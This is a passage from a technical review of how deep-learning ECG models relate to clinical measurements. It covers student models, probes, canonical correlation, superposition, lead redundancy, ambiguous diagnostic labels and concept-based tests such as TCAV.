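For the comparison, Attia and colleagues drew another 100,000 ECGs from the same archive. The patients' mean age was 58.7 years (standard deviation 15.7). The team used half the recordings to fit the models described below and the other half to test them. Each recording had 640 learned features from each network and 245 engineered features from the hospital's ECG software.

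The 245 engineered features consist of 25 kinds of measurement. Twenty are heights, areas and durations of waves, which the software measures in each of the 12 leads. The other five are the RR, PR, QT and corrected QT intervals and the QRS duration, each measured once for the whole recording. The features include no measure of ST-segment level, notches in the QRS complex or variation in the time between beats.

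### Copying the output with a student model

A student model is a simpler model trained to reproduce a network's output from engineered features alone. The first student was a linear regression:

ŷ = Zw + b

Here ŷ is the student's estimate of the network's output, Z is a table with one row per ECG and one column per engineered feature, w contains a weight for each feature, and b is a constant. Attia and colleagues scored the student by its R² on the 50,000 test recordings, comparing its estimates with the network's output rather than the patients' true age or sex. If the network estimates an age of 70 for a 50-year-old, the student should also estimate 70.

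The second student was a small neural network with layers of 128 and 64 units. It received the same 245 features but could combine them non-linearly, for example by weighting the QT interval differently at high heart rates.

For age, the linear student explained 57.1% of the variance in the network's output and the non-linear one 70.2%. For sex, the figures were 49.4% and 68.5%. (The paper's discussion section swaps the two non-linear figures.) The non-linear students did better by 13 and 19 percentage points, so how the measurements combine matters as well as their individual values. Part of the larger gain for sex may arise because the sex network outputs a probability, which is often close to 0 or 1, and a linear model fits such values poorly.

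With an R² of 0.702, the student's age estimates still differ considerably from the network's. If the network's estimates have a standard deviation of 13 years, the student's errors in reproducing them would have a standard deviation of 13 × √(1 − 0.702) ≈ 7 years, roughly the size of the network's own errors in estimating true age.

The 70% figure is a minimum, since a better student or more measurements might explain more. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) applied the same test to a language model that grades essays. Its students were random forests, which average the results of many decision trees, and they reached an R² of 0.81 to 0.95 on unseen essays. Essay grading is a different field with different features, but the result shows that a student can sometimes match a model's output much more closely.

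Even a small unexplained share can also contain what makes a network more accurate than a simpler model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and a linear student to copy it. The student matched the network's output with an R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, it scored 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the costs. The network's advantage over the directly fitted model must therefore have been in the 8% that the student missed. Attia and colleagues attribute their networks' superior performance partly to novel features in the unexplained part. But they scored the students only against the networks, so the test does not show whether that part makes the age estimates more accurate.

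### Canonical correlation analysis

The students copy only the final output. To compare the two whole sets of features, Attia and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis. This method finds a weighted sum of the learned features and a weighted sum of the engineered features that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ = max corr(Xa, Zb)

X is the table of 640 learned features, and a and b are the two lists of weights. The method then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has 245 pairs.

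In the age network, 13 pairs had a correlation of 0.85 or more, and 8 of these reached 0.9. In the sex network, 15 pairs reached 0.85, and 10 of these reached 0.9. Chance can't explain correlations this high, because the highest correlation between random numbers in tables of this size would be about 0.18.

The 245 engineered features overlap heavily. A tall R wave in one chest lead, for example, usually comes with a tall R wave in the next lead and a large area under both. Principal component analysis measures this overlap by replacing the features with uncorrelated weighted sums, starting with the one that contains the most variance. The first 14 sums contain 90% of the variance in all 245 features. Attia and colleagues therefore regard even 13 or 15 strongly correlated pairs as a substantial amount of shared information.

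The numbers are similar, but the 13 are sums that match well and the 14 are sums that contain most of the variance. Canonical correlation analysis finds sums that match, however little variance they contain. Suppose there were only two engineered features, uncorrelated with each other, with variances of 99 and 1. If the network encoded the second perfectly and the first not at all, the highest canonical correlation would be 1, but the network would have captured only 1% of the variance. The 13 sums could therefore be quite different from the 14. The number 14 also depends on whether the researchers first put microvolts and milliseconds on a common scale, whereas canonical correlations are the same in any units.

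### Reading single measurements out of the network

The third test asks how well the learned features can reproduce one engineered feature at a time. This is a probe, a simple model trained to read a known quantity out of an embedding. For engineered feature number i, the model is

ẑᵢ = Xvᵢ + cᵢ

with a weight in vᵢ for each of the 640 learned features and a constant cᵢ. The table gives R² on the test recordings for some of the measurements. Where the software measures a wave in every lead, the figure is for the lead with the best result.

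| Measurement | Age network | Sex network |
|---|---|---|
| RR interval (heart rate) | 0.835 | 0.818 |
| Maximum R amplitude | 0.824 | 0.862 |
| T-wave height | 0.774 | 0.794 |
| QRS duration | 0.670 | 0.753 |
| QT interval | 0.620 | 0.604 |
| P-wave duration | 0.573 | 0.523 |
| PR interval | 0.429 | 0.368 |
| T-wave duration | 0.248 | 0.255 |

The two networks were trained separately on different tasks, but the same measurements ranked near the top and bottom for both. The heights and areas of large waves were the easiest to read out, and the durations of small or indistinct waves were the hardest. The link between the measurements and age doesn't fully explain these results, because even the measurement most closely related to age, the maximum R amplitude, had an R² with age of only 0.13.

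The average R² over the whole list is 0.64 for both networks when each wave measurement is counted at its best lead. The other leads score no higher, so the true average over the 245 features is at most 0.64. R² measures shared variance more directly than the number of canonical pairs does, and it shows a weaker match, since a linear probe misses more than a third of the variance in an average measurement. None of the three tests measures how much of the variance in the 640 learned features the engineered features explain.

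A network may encode a measurement even when the R² is low. The embedding may hold the information in a non-linear form, which a linear probe would miss, or the measurement may be unreliable, as with any duration that depends on the end of the T wave. If 40% of the variance in recorded T-wave durations were random measurement error, even a perfect network could not achieve an R² above 0.6. Attia and colleagues suggest that the networks did not use some of the engineered features because these had no direct association with the task. That may be true, but the R² could also be low because the software measured those features badly.

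### Heart rate in the age network

Heart rate was the easiest measurement to read out of the age network, although the network was trained only to estimate age. By itself, heart rate is almost unrelated to age in these patients (R² = 0.0009).

One explanation is that the network encodes heart rate as a by-product of detecting QRS complexes. A ten-second recording contains 15 QRS complexes at 90 beats a minute and 10 at 60. A filter that responds to QRS complexes will produce more large values in the first case, and later layers that combine these values will probably reflect the number of complexes. Even a network with random weights might encode heart rate to some extent. Probing such a network would show how much of the 0.835 was due to training.

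Another explanation is that the network needs heart rate to interpret other measurements. A QT interval of 400 ms is normal at 60 beats a minute, but at 90, Bazett's formula corrects it to 490 ms, which is clearly prolonged. If the corrected interval helps to estimate age, heart rate is useful even though it does not itself correlate with age.

The probe would give the same result under either explanation, because it shows that the information is present in the embedding but not whether the later layers use it. Attia and colleagues take the heart-rate result as a sign that some learned features are natural to ECGs rather than specific to the task, which fits the first explanation. But they also write that the two networks "seem to utilize the same human-selected features", which the probe cannot establish.

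The review *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in aging clock models* (2023) makes the same inference, citing the Mayo study as finding that the RR interval and the maximum R and S amplitudes were among the most important features for estimating age. The probe read out these three measurements best from the age network, but that doesn't show that the network relies on them to estimate age. Researchers could test this for the RR interval by changing the heart rate in an ECG without altering the waves and seeing whether the estimated age changes.

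Pavluk, Theurl and colleagues (2025), in *AI-ECG-derived biological age as a predictor of mortality*, applied the Brazilian age network of Lima and colleagues to patients in Innsbruck and averaged saliency maps over 20,000 ECGs. The network was most sensitive to the P wave, whereas in the Mayo networks P-wave measurements ranked only in the middle for readability. Saliency maps have their own weaknesses, and the networks differ, but there is little reason to expect the most readable measurements to influence the output most.

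### What could the other 30% be?

Attia and colleagues offer three explanations for the part of the output that their students could not reproduce. The networks may have detected real signs that nobody has defined, including the overall impression that experienced doctors find hard to put into words. The human definitions may be too imprecise, so that the network measures a familiar property better than the software does. Or the networks may have learned false associations that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. An R² of 0.7 is equally compatible with all three, although the paper's title refers to "novel features".

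The missing information may also include features that cardiologists know but that are absent from the list of 245, such as the level of the ST segment or the variation between beats. Some of it may be specific to one training run. If a second network with different random starting weights gave somewhat different ages for the same patients, no list of measurements could be expected to explain that difference. Comparing two such networks would show how high an R² a student could reasonably reach.

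Studies that predict the patient's true condition help answer this question, because random quirks of a network would not make it more accurate. *On Merging Feature Engineering and Deep Learning* (Zvuloni, Read and colleagues, 2022) compared a deep network with a random forest on 2.3 million Brazilian ECGs. The forest was given more than 540 features, including measures of heart-rate variability. In predicting age, the forest reached an R² of 0.60 with an average error of 10.6 years, while the network reached 0.83 with an average error of 6.3 years. The network outperformed the forest at every training set size tested.

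Adding the engineered features to the network left its R² for predicting age at 0.83. This suggests that the network already captured whatever those features could contribute, plus information they lacked. The extra information predicted age in new patients, but it may still include false associations because those patients came from the same Brazilian telehealth service.

Zvuloni and colleagues also trained models for two tasks closer to ordinary cardiology, recognising six abnormalities of rhythm and conduction and predicting atrial fibrillation within five years. The random forest was as good as the network at recognising the abnormalities and only slightly worse at predicting atrial fibrillation. It reached its best performance on the six abnormalities with 100,000 recordings, whereas the network needed about 500,000. Zvuloni and colleagues attribute the network's larger advantage in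 estimating age to the fact that cardiologists designed the measurements to diagnose heart disease.

Detecting a weak heart muscle is a more surprising case, because doctors had no reliable way to do it from an ECG before deep learning. Hughes, Somani and colleagues (2024), in *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction*, trained several models on Stanford patients to detect an LVEF below 35%. A decision-tree model using 555 automatic measurements had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.94 for a deep network. A linear model using five measurements reached 0.86, and the height of the T wave in lead aVR alone reached 0.77. The standard measurements evidently contained most of the information the network needed for this task, although nobody had combined them in this way. However, models with similar AUROCs can still disagree about individual patients, so these results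 don't show how much of the network's output the measurements explain.

In *Using explainable AI to investigate electrocardiogram changes during healthy aging*, Ott, Schaubelt and colleagues (2023) show how much the comparison between standard measurements and a deep network depends on which measurements are used. They predicted which of 15 age groups healthy people belonged to from a single ECG lead. Measurements of individual beats gave an average AUROC of 0.70, and a deep network that saw three seconds at a time gave 0.74. Adding heart-rate variability, calculated over recordings that averaged 19 minutes, raised the AUROC for the measurements to 0.77. The test set had only 219 people, so these differences are uncertain.

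| Task | Measure | Engineered features | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six rhythm and conduction abnormalities (Zvuloni and colleagues) | Average precision-recall score, from 0 to 1 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Atrial fibrillation within five years (Zvuloni and colleagues) | AUROC | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| LVEF below 35% (Hughes and colleagues) | AUROC | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Age group in healthy people (Ott and colleagues) | AUROC | 0.70 to 0.77 | 0.74 |
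| Age in years (Zvuloni and colleagues) | R² | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Comparing a network with only a few standard measurements exaggerates how much of its output such measurements can't explain. *Patient Contrastive Learning* (Diamant, Reinertsen and colleagues, 2021) found that 320 learned features predicted age, sex and an enlarged left ventricle far better than seven standard measurements did. But the seven were heart rate, three intervals and three axes, with none of the wave heights that doctors use to diagnose an enlarged ventricle.

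The networks may also lose part of their advantage in other populations. When Hughes and colleagues tested their models on UK Biobank, a study of mostly healthy British volunteers, the five-measurement linear model kept an AUROC of 0.83, while the deep network fell to 0.74 (0.72 in the paper's table). They suspect that differences in how the ECG machines process the signal explain the drop, and the result rests on only 96 volunteers with a low LVEF out of 34,280. At Columbia University's hospital in New York, the network still outperformed the linear model, 0.88 to 0.80.

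### The Mayo age network in UK Biobank

Libiseller-Egger, Phelan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-derived cardiovascular age shares a genetic basis with other cardiac phenotypes*, applied the Mayo age network to 36,349 people in UK Biobank. A linear regression on the ECG machine's automatic measurements explained 8% of the variance in true age and 22% of the variance in the network's estimates. They regard the higher percentage for the estimates as a sign that the network relies on information in these measurements. However, some difference is likely anyway, because the network's estimate depends only on the ECG, while much of the variation in true age may not be reflected in the ECG.

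The 22% is far below the Mayo figures. Since the UK Biobank model was linear, it is fairer to compare its result with the linear student's 57.1%. Several differences could explain the remaining gap.

UK Biobank has fewer measurements. *ECG-LLM* lists them as heart rate, a few intervals and durations, and the electrical axes of the P wave, QRS complex and T wave. If Libiseller-Egger and colleagues used a similar set, their model had no wave heights or areas. At Mayo, the measurement most closely related to both age and sex was a wave height.

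The people were also more alike. Their ages had a standard deviation of 7.6 years, compared with 15.7 at Mayo, and fewer than 6% had a heart or circulatory condition more serious than high blood pressure. A rough calculation shows how much the age range could matter. Suppose that the explained variance shrinks in proportion to the variance in true age, while the unexplained variance stays the same:

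0.571 × (7.6 / 15.7)² / [0.571 × (7.6 / 15.7)² + 0.429] ≈ 0.24

The age range alone could therefore reduce 57% to about 24%. This is close to 22% partly by luck, because the unexplained variance would probably shrink too in a healthier group. The UK Biobank recordings were also noisier than those from Mayo and needed filtering, which may have added errors unrelated to any measurement. The 22% is therefore poor evidence that most of the network's output is new to cardiology.

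Libiseller-Egger and colleagues then looked for genetic variants associated with the difference between estimated and true age. Among 34,432 people and about 6.4 million variants, eight regions of the genome passed the usual strict threshold for significance. Several contain genes with known roles in the heart, including *SCN5A*, which encodes part of a sodium channel that heart muscle cells need to depolarise, and *TTN*, which encodes titin, a protein that makes muscle elastic. Common variants together explained about 12% of the variation in the age difference, similar to the figure for atrial fibrillation. Variants linked to longevity or to telomere length, a general marker of ageing, were mostly absent.

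These results make it unlikely that the network's errors are only noise, because noise would not be associated with heart genes. But they don't show that the unexplained part of the output is physiological, because the age difference also includes the part that standard measurements can explain. Variants in *SCN5A*, for example, could act through the PR interval or QRS duration. A stronger test would first remove the part of the age difference that the measurements predict, then test what is left for genetic associations.

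### Probes on newer models

Work on ECG foundation models has mostly used probes rather than the student-model test. *CardioJEPA* (2026) adds a useful control. Its embeddings come from training on ECGs together with images of the heart, so a probe might predict QRS duration from heart size alone. The researchers therefore use a linear model to predict the PR interval, QRS duration, corrected QT interval and P-wave duration from five measures of the heart's structure and function, and subtract these predictions before fitting the probes. If the probes still succeed, the embedding contains electrical information beyond those five measures, though this doesn't show that a prediction depends on it. *CADENCE* (2026) goes beyond probes for single measurements, using a sparse dictionary to recover 49 measurement concepts from a foundation model.

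Other studies retrain the whole network to predict measurements, which is an easier test because the network can learn what it previously lacked. Even so, the eight foundation models in *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (2025) predicted the corrected QT interval with average errors of 17 to 21 ms, large enough to change a borderline diagnosis. The baseline's average error was 27 ms.

P-wave duration gives the most inconsistent results. In *Reading the Whole Heart* (2026), none of the retrained models could predict it (R² of zero or below), although they could predict other intervals. Yet *ECG-LLM* had some of its best results on P-wave duration in UK Biobank, and the Mayo probes reached an R² above 0.5 in the best lead. The studies used different models, tests and labels. *Reading the Whole Heart* calculated the duration from start and end points that software had marked in an American hospital database.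 P waves are small, so an error of a few milliseconds at either end could hide much of the real variation between patients. Researchers would need to check how reliably the software makes a measurement before concluding that a network has not learned it.

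## Why does one learned feature rarely match one clinical measurement?

The Mayo probes needed a weighted sum of all 640 learned features to read out a single measurement such as heart rate. Single learned features match measurements much less well. *ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026) compared six ECG foundation models on 49 waveform measurements from PTB-XL. Each model's embedding has 768 numbers, or units. A linear probe on all the units had an average correlation of 0.65 to 0.77 with the measurements, depending on the model. The best single unit for each measurement had an average correlation of only 0.30 to 0.42, and a unit with a correlation of 0.42 explains 18% of the variance. The mismatch has several causes, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

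### Information spread over many units

Suppose that two measurements, a and b, are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. A network could store each in its own unit, but it could also store

u = (a + b) / √2 and v = (a − b) / √2

The new axes lie at 45 degrees to the old ones. Each unit now has a correlation of about 0.71 with both measurements (−0.71 between v and b), so neither unit looks like a clean measure of anything. Yet a probe that combines the units recovers both measurements exactly:

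a = (u + v) / √2 and b = (u − v) / √2

A unit's correlation with each measurement shrinks as the unit combines more measurements. If a network spread eight uncorrelated measurements evenly over eight units, each unit would have a correlation of 1/√8 ≈ 0.35 with each measurement, which is close to the correlations of the best single units in Duan's comparison.

Training often does not favor giving each measurement its own unit. Suppose the next layer needs 3a + b, where a and b are two measurements. It can apply weights of 3 and 1 to a and b, or about 2.83 and 1.41 to the mixtures u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2, with the same result. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the general argument that multiplying an embedding by any invertible matrix, and the weights that follow by its inverse, changes the units but leaves the model's output identical. *Not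 all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that in a two-layer linear network the hidden values can drift continuously while the output stays the same.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that, under certain conditions, two networks that always give the same probabilities must have embeddings that differ only by an invertible linear map. A linear probe would then work equally well on both, even if no unit in one matched a unit in the other. For a classifier, the proof requires more classes than there are numbers in the embedding. A network that distinguishes men from women or recognises six abnormalities has far too few classes, so two equally good versions could differ in more complicated ways. Contrastive training can meet the condition because it gives the network a great many possible answers.

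Single units are not completely arbitrary. Steps such as setting negative values to zero act on each unit separately, so mixing the units before such a step changes the result. Elhage and colleagues argue that this can encourage features to line up with units. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 12 language models by pairing units in one model with the most similar units in another. The average correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is tiny, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The best rotation they found matched considerably better than the original units. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that harder tasks should push networks further toward unit-by-unit agreement.

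Duan's results hint at something similar in ECG models, since the best of several thousand random directions had an average correlation of only 0.19 to 0.29 with the measurements. But these correlations aren't directly comparable with those of the original units, because the procedure also set most of the values along the random directions to zero.

Linear probes and canonical correlation analysis can both handle information spread across many units, which inspecting units one at a time can't do, however many ECGs are available. But a probe requires someone to name the quantity first, so it can't discover a sign that nobody has measured.

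### More features than units

Superposition is harder to reverse than a rotation. A network in superposition stores more features than it has units, so some features have to share units. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with small networks trained on artificial data. One network had to compress five features of differing importance into two units and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

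Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the case of one opposite pair. Suppose that two unrelated findings each occur in 5% of ECGs, and that one unit is 1 when only the first is present, −1 when only the second is present, and 0 otherwise. Reading positive values as the first finding and negative values as the second goes wrong only when both occur together, in 0.25% of ECGs. For each finding, this gives

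R² = 1 − 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.95

A linear probe can miss information that the network holds because it can't treat positive and negative values differently. Its R² is 0.5 no matter how rare the findings are.

Features can share units only if few are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by storing red, green and blue in two units, as directions 120 degrees apart. A dark red (one-third red only) then gets the same two numbers as a salmon pink (full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue). If each colour can contain at most two of the three, no two colours get the same numbers.

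This makes superposition more plausible for some clinical concepts than for others. Most patients have no pacemaker and no bundle branch block, so features for these findings could share units with little interference. Heart rate and QRS duration have a value in almost every recording, so their features would interfere with each other nearly all the time if they shared units.

*CADENCE* presents its results as direct evidence of superposition in an ECG foundation model. Across 16 diagnoses, the average AUROC was 0.78 for the best single unit, 0.88 for the best dictionary feature and 0.93 for a linear probe on all the units. But ordinary rotation would produce the same pattern, and the best of 8,192 dictionary features has an advantage over the best of 768 units because there are more to choose from. For the 49 measurements in Duan's study, the best dictionary feature did slightly worse than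 the best unit, with an average of 0.27 versus 0.34. This is consistent with superposition mattering less for basic measurements, although the dictionaries may also have lost some information.

No rotation can undo superposition, because 2,000 features cannot each have their own axis when there are only 768. A sparse autoencoder can in principle separate the features if few are active at once, but it finds partly different features each time researchers train it. In a wider network, fewer features would have to share units, but the features could still be rotated relative to the units.

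### Twelve leads, eight independent signals

The limb leads add a redundancy that exists before the network computes anything. Given leads I and II, the other four follow by arithmetic:

III = II − I

aVR = −(I + II) / 2

aVL = I − II / 2

aVF = II − I / 2

A standard 12-lead ECG has only eight independent signals, because any two of the six limb leads determine the other four. Networks can therefore compute the same function from different leads. Suppose a network has a first-layer filter that uses only aVL. Replacing aVL with I − II/2 gives a filter that uses leads I and II, and replacing it with (I − III)/2 gives one that uses I and III. All three versions of the network produce the same output for every real ECG. An attribution method could give aVL all the credit in the first version and none in the other two, and each attribution map would be faithful to its network. A finding that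 a network relies on aVL is therefore also a finding about leads I and II.

Blanking aVL doesn't settle the matter, because leads I and II then contradict it, and the network may be reacting to the contradiction.

Training a network on only the eight independent leads removes the exact duplication, and ECG-JEPA, one of Duan's six models, already uses only these leads. For the other models, Duan recalculated the four dependent leads from leads I and II and used the result as input. The average correlation between the best single units and the measurements changed by at most 0.0006, so small inconsistencies between the recorded leads were evidently not useful to the models for these measurements.

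Using eight leads doesn't remove all ambiguity, because neighbouring chest leads still record much of the same activity. The choice of leads I and II is also a convention, since aVL and aVF contain the same information.

### Measurements that rise and fall together

Engineered features also overlap because one can contain another. The QRS complex is part of the QT interval, so if slow conduction widens the complex by 40 ms and nothing else changes, the QT interval also grows by 40 ms. A unit that responded only to QRS duration would still correlate with QT. *CADENCE* shows this effect inside a foundation model by describing each diagnosis with its average pattern of dictionary-feature activity. On a scale where 1 means identical, the pattern for a prolonged corrected QT interval had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.79 to those for conditions that widen the QRS complex.

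When measurements overlap, there is no unique way to divide the credit among them. Suppose that a network's output depends only on the height of the R wave in lead V5, and that the height in the neighbouring lead V4 has a correlation of 0.95 with it. A student model given V4 alone would reach an R² of 0.95² ≈ 0.90, and adding V5 would raise it to 1. In the opposite order, V5 would reach 1 and V4 would add nothing. The Shapley value averages the two orders:

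V5: (1 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.55

V4: (0.90 + 0) / 2 = 0.45

V4 gets nearly half the credit, although the network ignores it.

With enough accurate data, a regression on the heights in V4 and V5 could find the right answer, because the two are not perfectly correlated. But if the software measures V5 with some error, V4 helps correct the error and gets a positive weight again. Principal components avoid the overlap, but each is a weighted sum of heights and areas from a dozen leads and has no clinical name.

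A better test is to change one measurement in an ECG, hold the others fixed and see whether the output changes. This is possible for the two R waves, at least in a synthetic trace. But widening the QRS complex must either lengthen the QT interval or shorten the rest of it, so the researcher has to choose between two edits that test different things. Where measurements can't be changed separately, it would be more honest to attribute the output to a group of them, such as "R-wave height in the left chest leads", than to a single one.

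### An averaged beat against ten seconds of signal

None of these causes explains why the Mayo student models failed to reproduce about 30% of the networks' output. A student model is trained to match a network's output, not its internal units, so it doesn't matter how the network arranges its features. Overlap between measurements doesn't stop them from predicting the output well together. Differences in the input, however, limit how closely even the best student can match the output.

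Attia and colleagues took their engineered features from a single representative beat, apart from a few such as the average RR interval, while the networks received ten seconds of signal. *CADENCE* gives examples of what a single beat leaves out. One of its dictionary features is active on a premature, unusually wide beat and the pause after it, but not on the normal beats around it. ECG software typically excludes such a beat before averaging, so none of the 245 Mayo measurements describes it. Another feature is active in atrial fibrillation on the irregular baseline between QRS complexes, and averaging would smooth much of that baseline away. A third is active on the long flat stretches between beats and identifies a slow heart rhythm with an AUROC of 0.98. This feature does have a close counterpart among the standard measurements, the average RR interval.

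Clinical thresholds create another mismatch. Suppose a learned feature tracked QRS duration perfectly, and a researcher compared it with the label "wide QRS", which applied to the 5% of ECGs with the longest QRS durations. If the durations followed a bell curve, the correlation between the feature and the label would be only 0.47, because the label treats all durations below the threshold as the same. The AUROC would still be a perfect 1. Correlations with yes-or-no labels can therefore make a good match look poor.

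These problems, like errors in the measurements themselves, are easier to fix than superposition. Researchers can measure every beat separately, add measures of variation between beats and check a sample of the intervals by hand. They can also give the network only an averaged beat, as Hicks and colleagues did, so that the network and the measurements use the same signal. Collecting more ECGs and measuring them with the same software would only give a more precise estimate of the same mismatch.

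### Concepts without a fixed definition

Some clinical concepts have no fixed definition. Calle, Timmermans and De Pooter (2022), in *Defining left bundle branch block*, note that doctors have proposed many criteria for this diagnosis, based on sources as different as experiments on dogs and recordings from inside the human heart. The European Society of Cardiology changed its criteria between 2013 and 2021.

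*Aortic valve implantation-induced conduction block as a framework* compares definitions of left bundle branch block in patients who developed it after receiving an artificial aortic valve. In these patients, the block is fairly certain to be near the start of the left bundle. All the patients had a notched or slurred QRS complex in the leads facing the left side of the heart. The 2013 European definition and one proposed by Strauss agreed well with the diagnosis, but the 2009 American definition agreed poorly. A network that learned one definition perfectly would therefore seem to make mistakes when tested against another.

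The choice also affects treatment. According to *Useful Electrocardiographic Signs to Support the Prediction of Favorable Response*, patients with a wide QRS complex get different recommendations for resynchronisation therapy, a kind of pacing that coordinates the ventricles, depending on whether they meet the definition of left bundle branch block. The review cites Strauss's estimate that 30% of patients diagnosed with this block actually have a thickened left ventricle and a block in only one branch of the left bundle. It adds that the standard 12-lead ECG cannot show the site of the block with certainty.

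Readers disagree even when they use the same criteria. In *Inter-observer agreement in athletes ECG interpretation using the recent international recommendations*, three observers with different levels of expertise applied one set of rules to the same ECGs. Pairs of observers agreed on 85 to 91% of them. The usual way to correct for lucky agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

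Kappa for agreement between observers ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. An agreement of 85% with a kappa of 0.54 implies that the two observers would have agreed on about 67% of the ECGs by chance. Athletes may be a difficult case, because training changes the heart in ways that can resemble disease. A network that copied one of these two observers perfectly would match the other on only 85% of the ECGs. The mismatch on the other 15% would come from disagreement between the observers, so it couldn't be used to judge what the network had learned.

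An ambiguous label remains ambiguous even with a larger network or a more flexible probe. Taking a majority vote among several readers makes labels more consistent, and the agreement between readers indicates how well a network could reasonably be expected to perform. However, deciding which definition fits the physiology requires evidence from outside the ECG, such as a recording from inside the heart. Researchers without such evidence can still test a learned feature against individual signs, such as QRS width and notching, instead of the diagnostic label.

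## Can learned features be separated and given clinical names?

A single unit of an embedding rarely matches a clinical measurement, but a direction that combines many units may still have clinical meaning. Some researchers choose a concept in advance, such as a wide QRS complex, and test whether the network's predictions depend on it. Others use an algorithm to split the embedding into features and then try to name them. These names are harder to check, but testing only concepts chosen in advance cannot reveal a sign that nobody has described.

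### Defining a concept by examples

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced concept activation vectors, which represent concepts as directions in the embedding. To find the vector for a wide QRS complex, a researcher collects ECGs with wide complexes and a random set without them, then records the network's embeddings of both sets at one layer. A linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the ECGs with wide complexes.

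So far this is just a probe for a yes-or-no concept. The full test, called TCAV, also checks whether a prediction depends on the concept. For each ECG x with a given diagnosis, it calculates

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the embedding, h is the rest of the network, which turns the embedding into a score for the diagnosis, and v is the concept activation vector. The gradient ∇h lists how quickly the score changes as each unit increases. If an embedding had only two units, with a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a concept vector of (0.8, 0.6), S would be 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28. Because S is positive, moving the embedding slightly toward "wide QRS" would raise the score.

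The TCAV score is the share of ECGs with the diagnosis that have a positive S. The score is 1 if the concept always raises the prediction and 0 if it always lowers it. It should be about 0.5 for an irrelevant concept.

The Mayo probes could not show whether the later layers used heart rate, and TCAV at least addresses that question. But TCAV counts only whether a concept would raise or lower each prediction, not by how much, so a concept that barely affects the prediction can score as high as one that dominates it. The concept vector also captures anything else that distinguishes the concept examples from the comparison examples. Patients with a wide QRS complex often have inverted T waves too, so a vector for "wide QRS" may partly represent inverted T waves.

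### Cardiologists' rules in two networks

Wagner and colleagues applied TCAV to the two networks whose saliency maps they had compared with textbook criteria. For each of three diagnoses, they tested the rule that agreed best with the labels in PTB-XL. For left bundle branch block, the rule was a QRS duration of at least 120 ms. For an enlarged left ventricle, it was the voltage rule for leads V5 and V1, with a threshold of 3.5 mV. For an old infarction, they combined three criteria for abnormal Q waves and related changes. They also tested age over 75 and female sex as concepts, though neither is a sign of disease.

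A concept vector depends on the random comparison ECGs and on the network's starting weights, so a single vector can give a high score by chance. Wagner and colleagues therefore trained each network ten times and fitted ten vectors to each trained version, drawing new comparison ECGs every time. This gave 100 scores for every combination of layer, concept and diagnosis. They relied on a result only if the linear classifier separated the examples with more than 70% accuracy and the middle half of the 100 scores spanned less than 0.25 and excluded 0.5.

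Each rule raised the score for its own diagnosis in both networks and in nearly every layer. Wide QRS complexes and abnormal Q waves also lowered the score for a normal ECG. The voltage rule did not consistently lower that score, probably because many healthy people meet the rule. It did lower the score for infarction, which is consistent with the tendency of infarctions to shrink the R wave.

The networks received no information about age or sex, but both learned something related to them. In the deeper network, the concept of being over 75 raised the scores for all the diseases, though only in two layers. Female sex raised the score for a normal ECG in both networks, which partly reflects how common normal ECGs are among the women in PTB-XL. In the shallower network, female sex also raised the score for infarctions at the front of the heart. Wagner and colleagues suspect mislabelling. They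 examined ten ECGs from women with this diagnosis and judged that they would count as normal variants under modern standards.

These results identify a property by name, which a heat map cannot do. However, as with the saliency maps, the agreement is unsurprising because the labels largely reflect the same rules. The test also doesn't fully separate QRS width from the other signs of left bundle branch block. Examples of wide complexes from patients with other conditions, such as right bundle branch block, would help isolate the width.

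The choice of concept matters just as much. *ExECG* (Jang and Jo, 2026), which presents a software toolkit for explaining ECG models, tested an atrial fibrillation detector against four concepts. Atrial fibrillation scored well above 0.5 in every layer, while abnormal T waves and a slow heart rate stayed close to 0.5. But the examples of atrial fibrillation were ECGs with that diagnosis, so almost any accurate detector would score high on it. Testing missing P waves and irregular beat intervals separately would reveal more about how the detector works.

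### Following one unit at a time

Concept relevance propagation starts from the network's units instead of a list of concepts. Like layer-wise relevance propagation, it traces a prediction's score back to the input, but it keeps only the part that flows through one chosen unit, so each unit gets its own heat map. Researchers can then rank the units by their average relevance over a dataset and look at the ECGs in which a unit is most relevant.

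In *Distilling knowledge from AI models used to detect heart conditions*, Wolff, Ammar and Demler (2026) applied this method to a network that detects atrial fibrillation. They trained the network on PTB-XL to imitate an existing ECG model and tested it on a second dataset, where it reached an AUROC of 0.96. Keeping only the 25 most relevant units in the last layer, fewer than 0.5% of the total, changed the AUROC by just 0.01, so those units were evidently sufficient for the diagnosis.

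Those units were harder to name. Units in the lower layers tended to follow particular waves, but a clinical expert who reviewed the results across the whole dataset found that units in the intermediate layers often combined several medical concepts. The network's reasoning had seemed interpretable on individual ECGs, so a few well-chosen examples would have made these units look much easier to interpret than they are. Wolff and colleagues suggest training networks to keep concepts separate from the start.

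### Sorting the moments of an ECG into clusters

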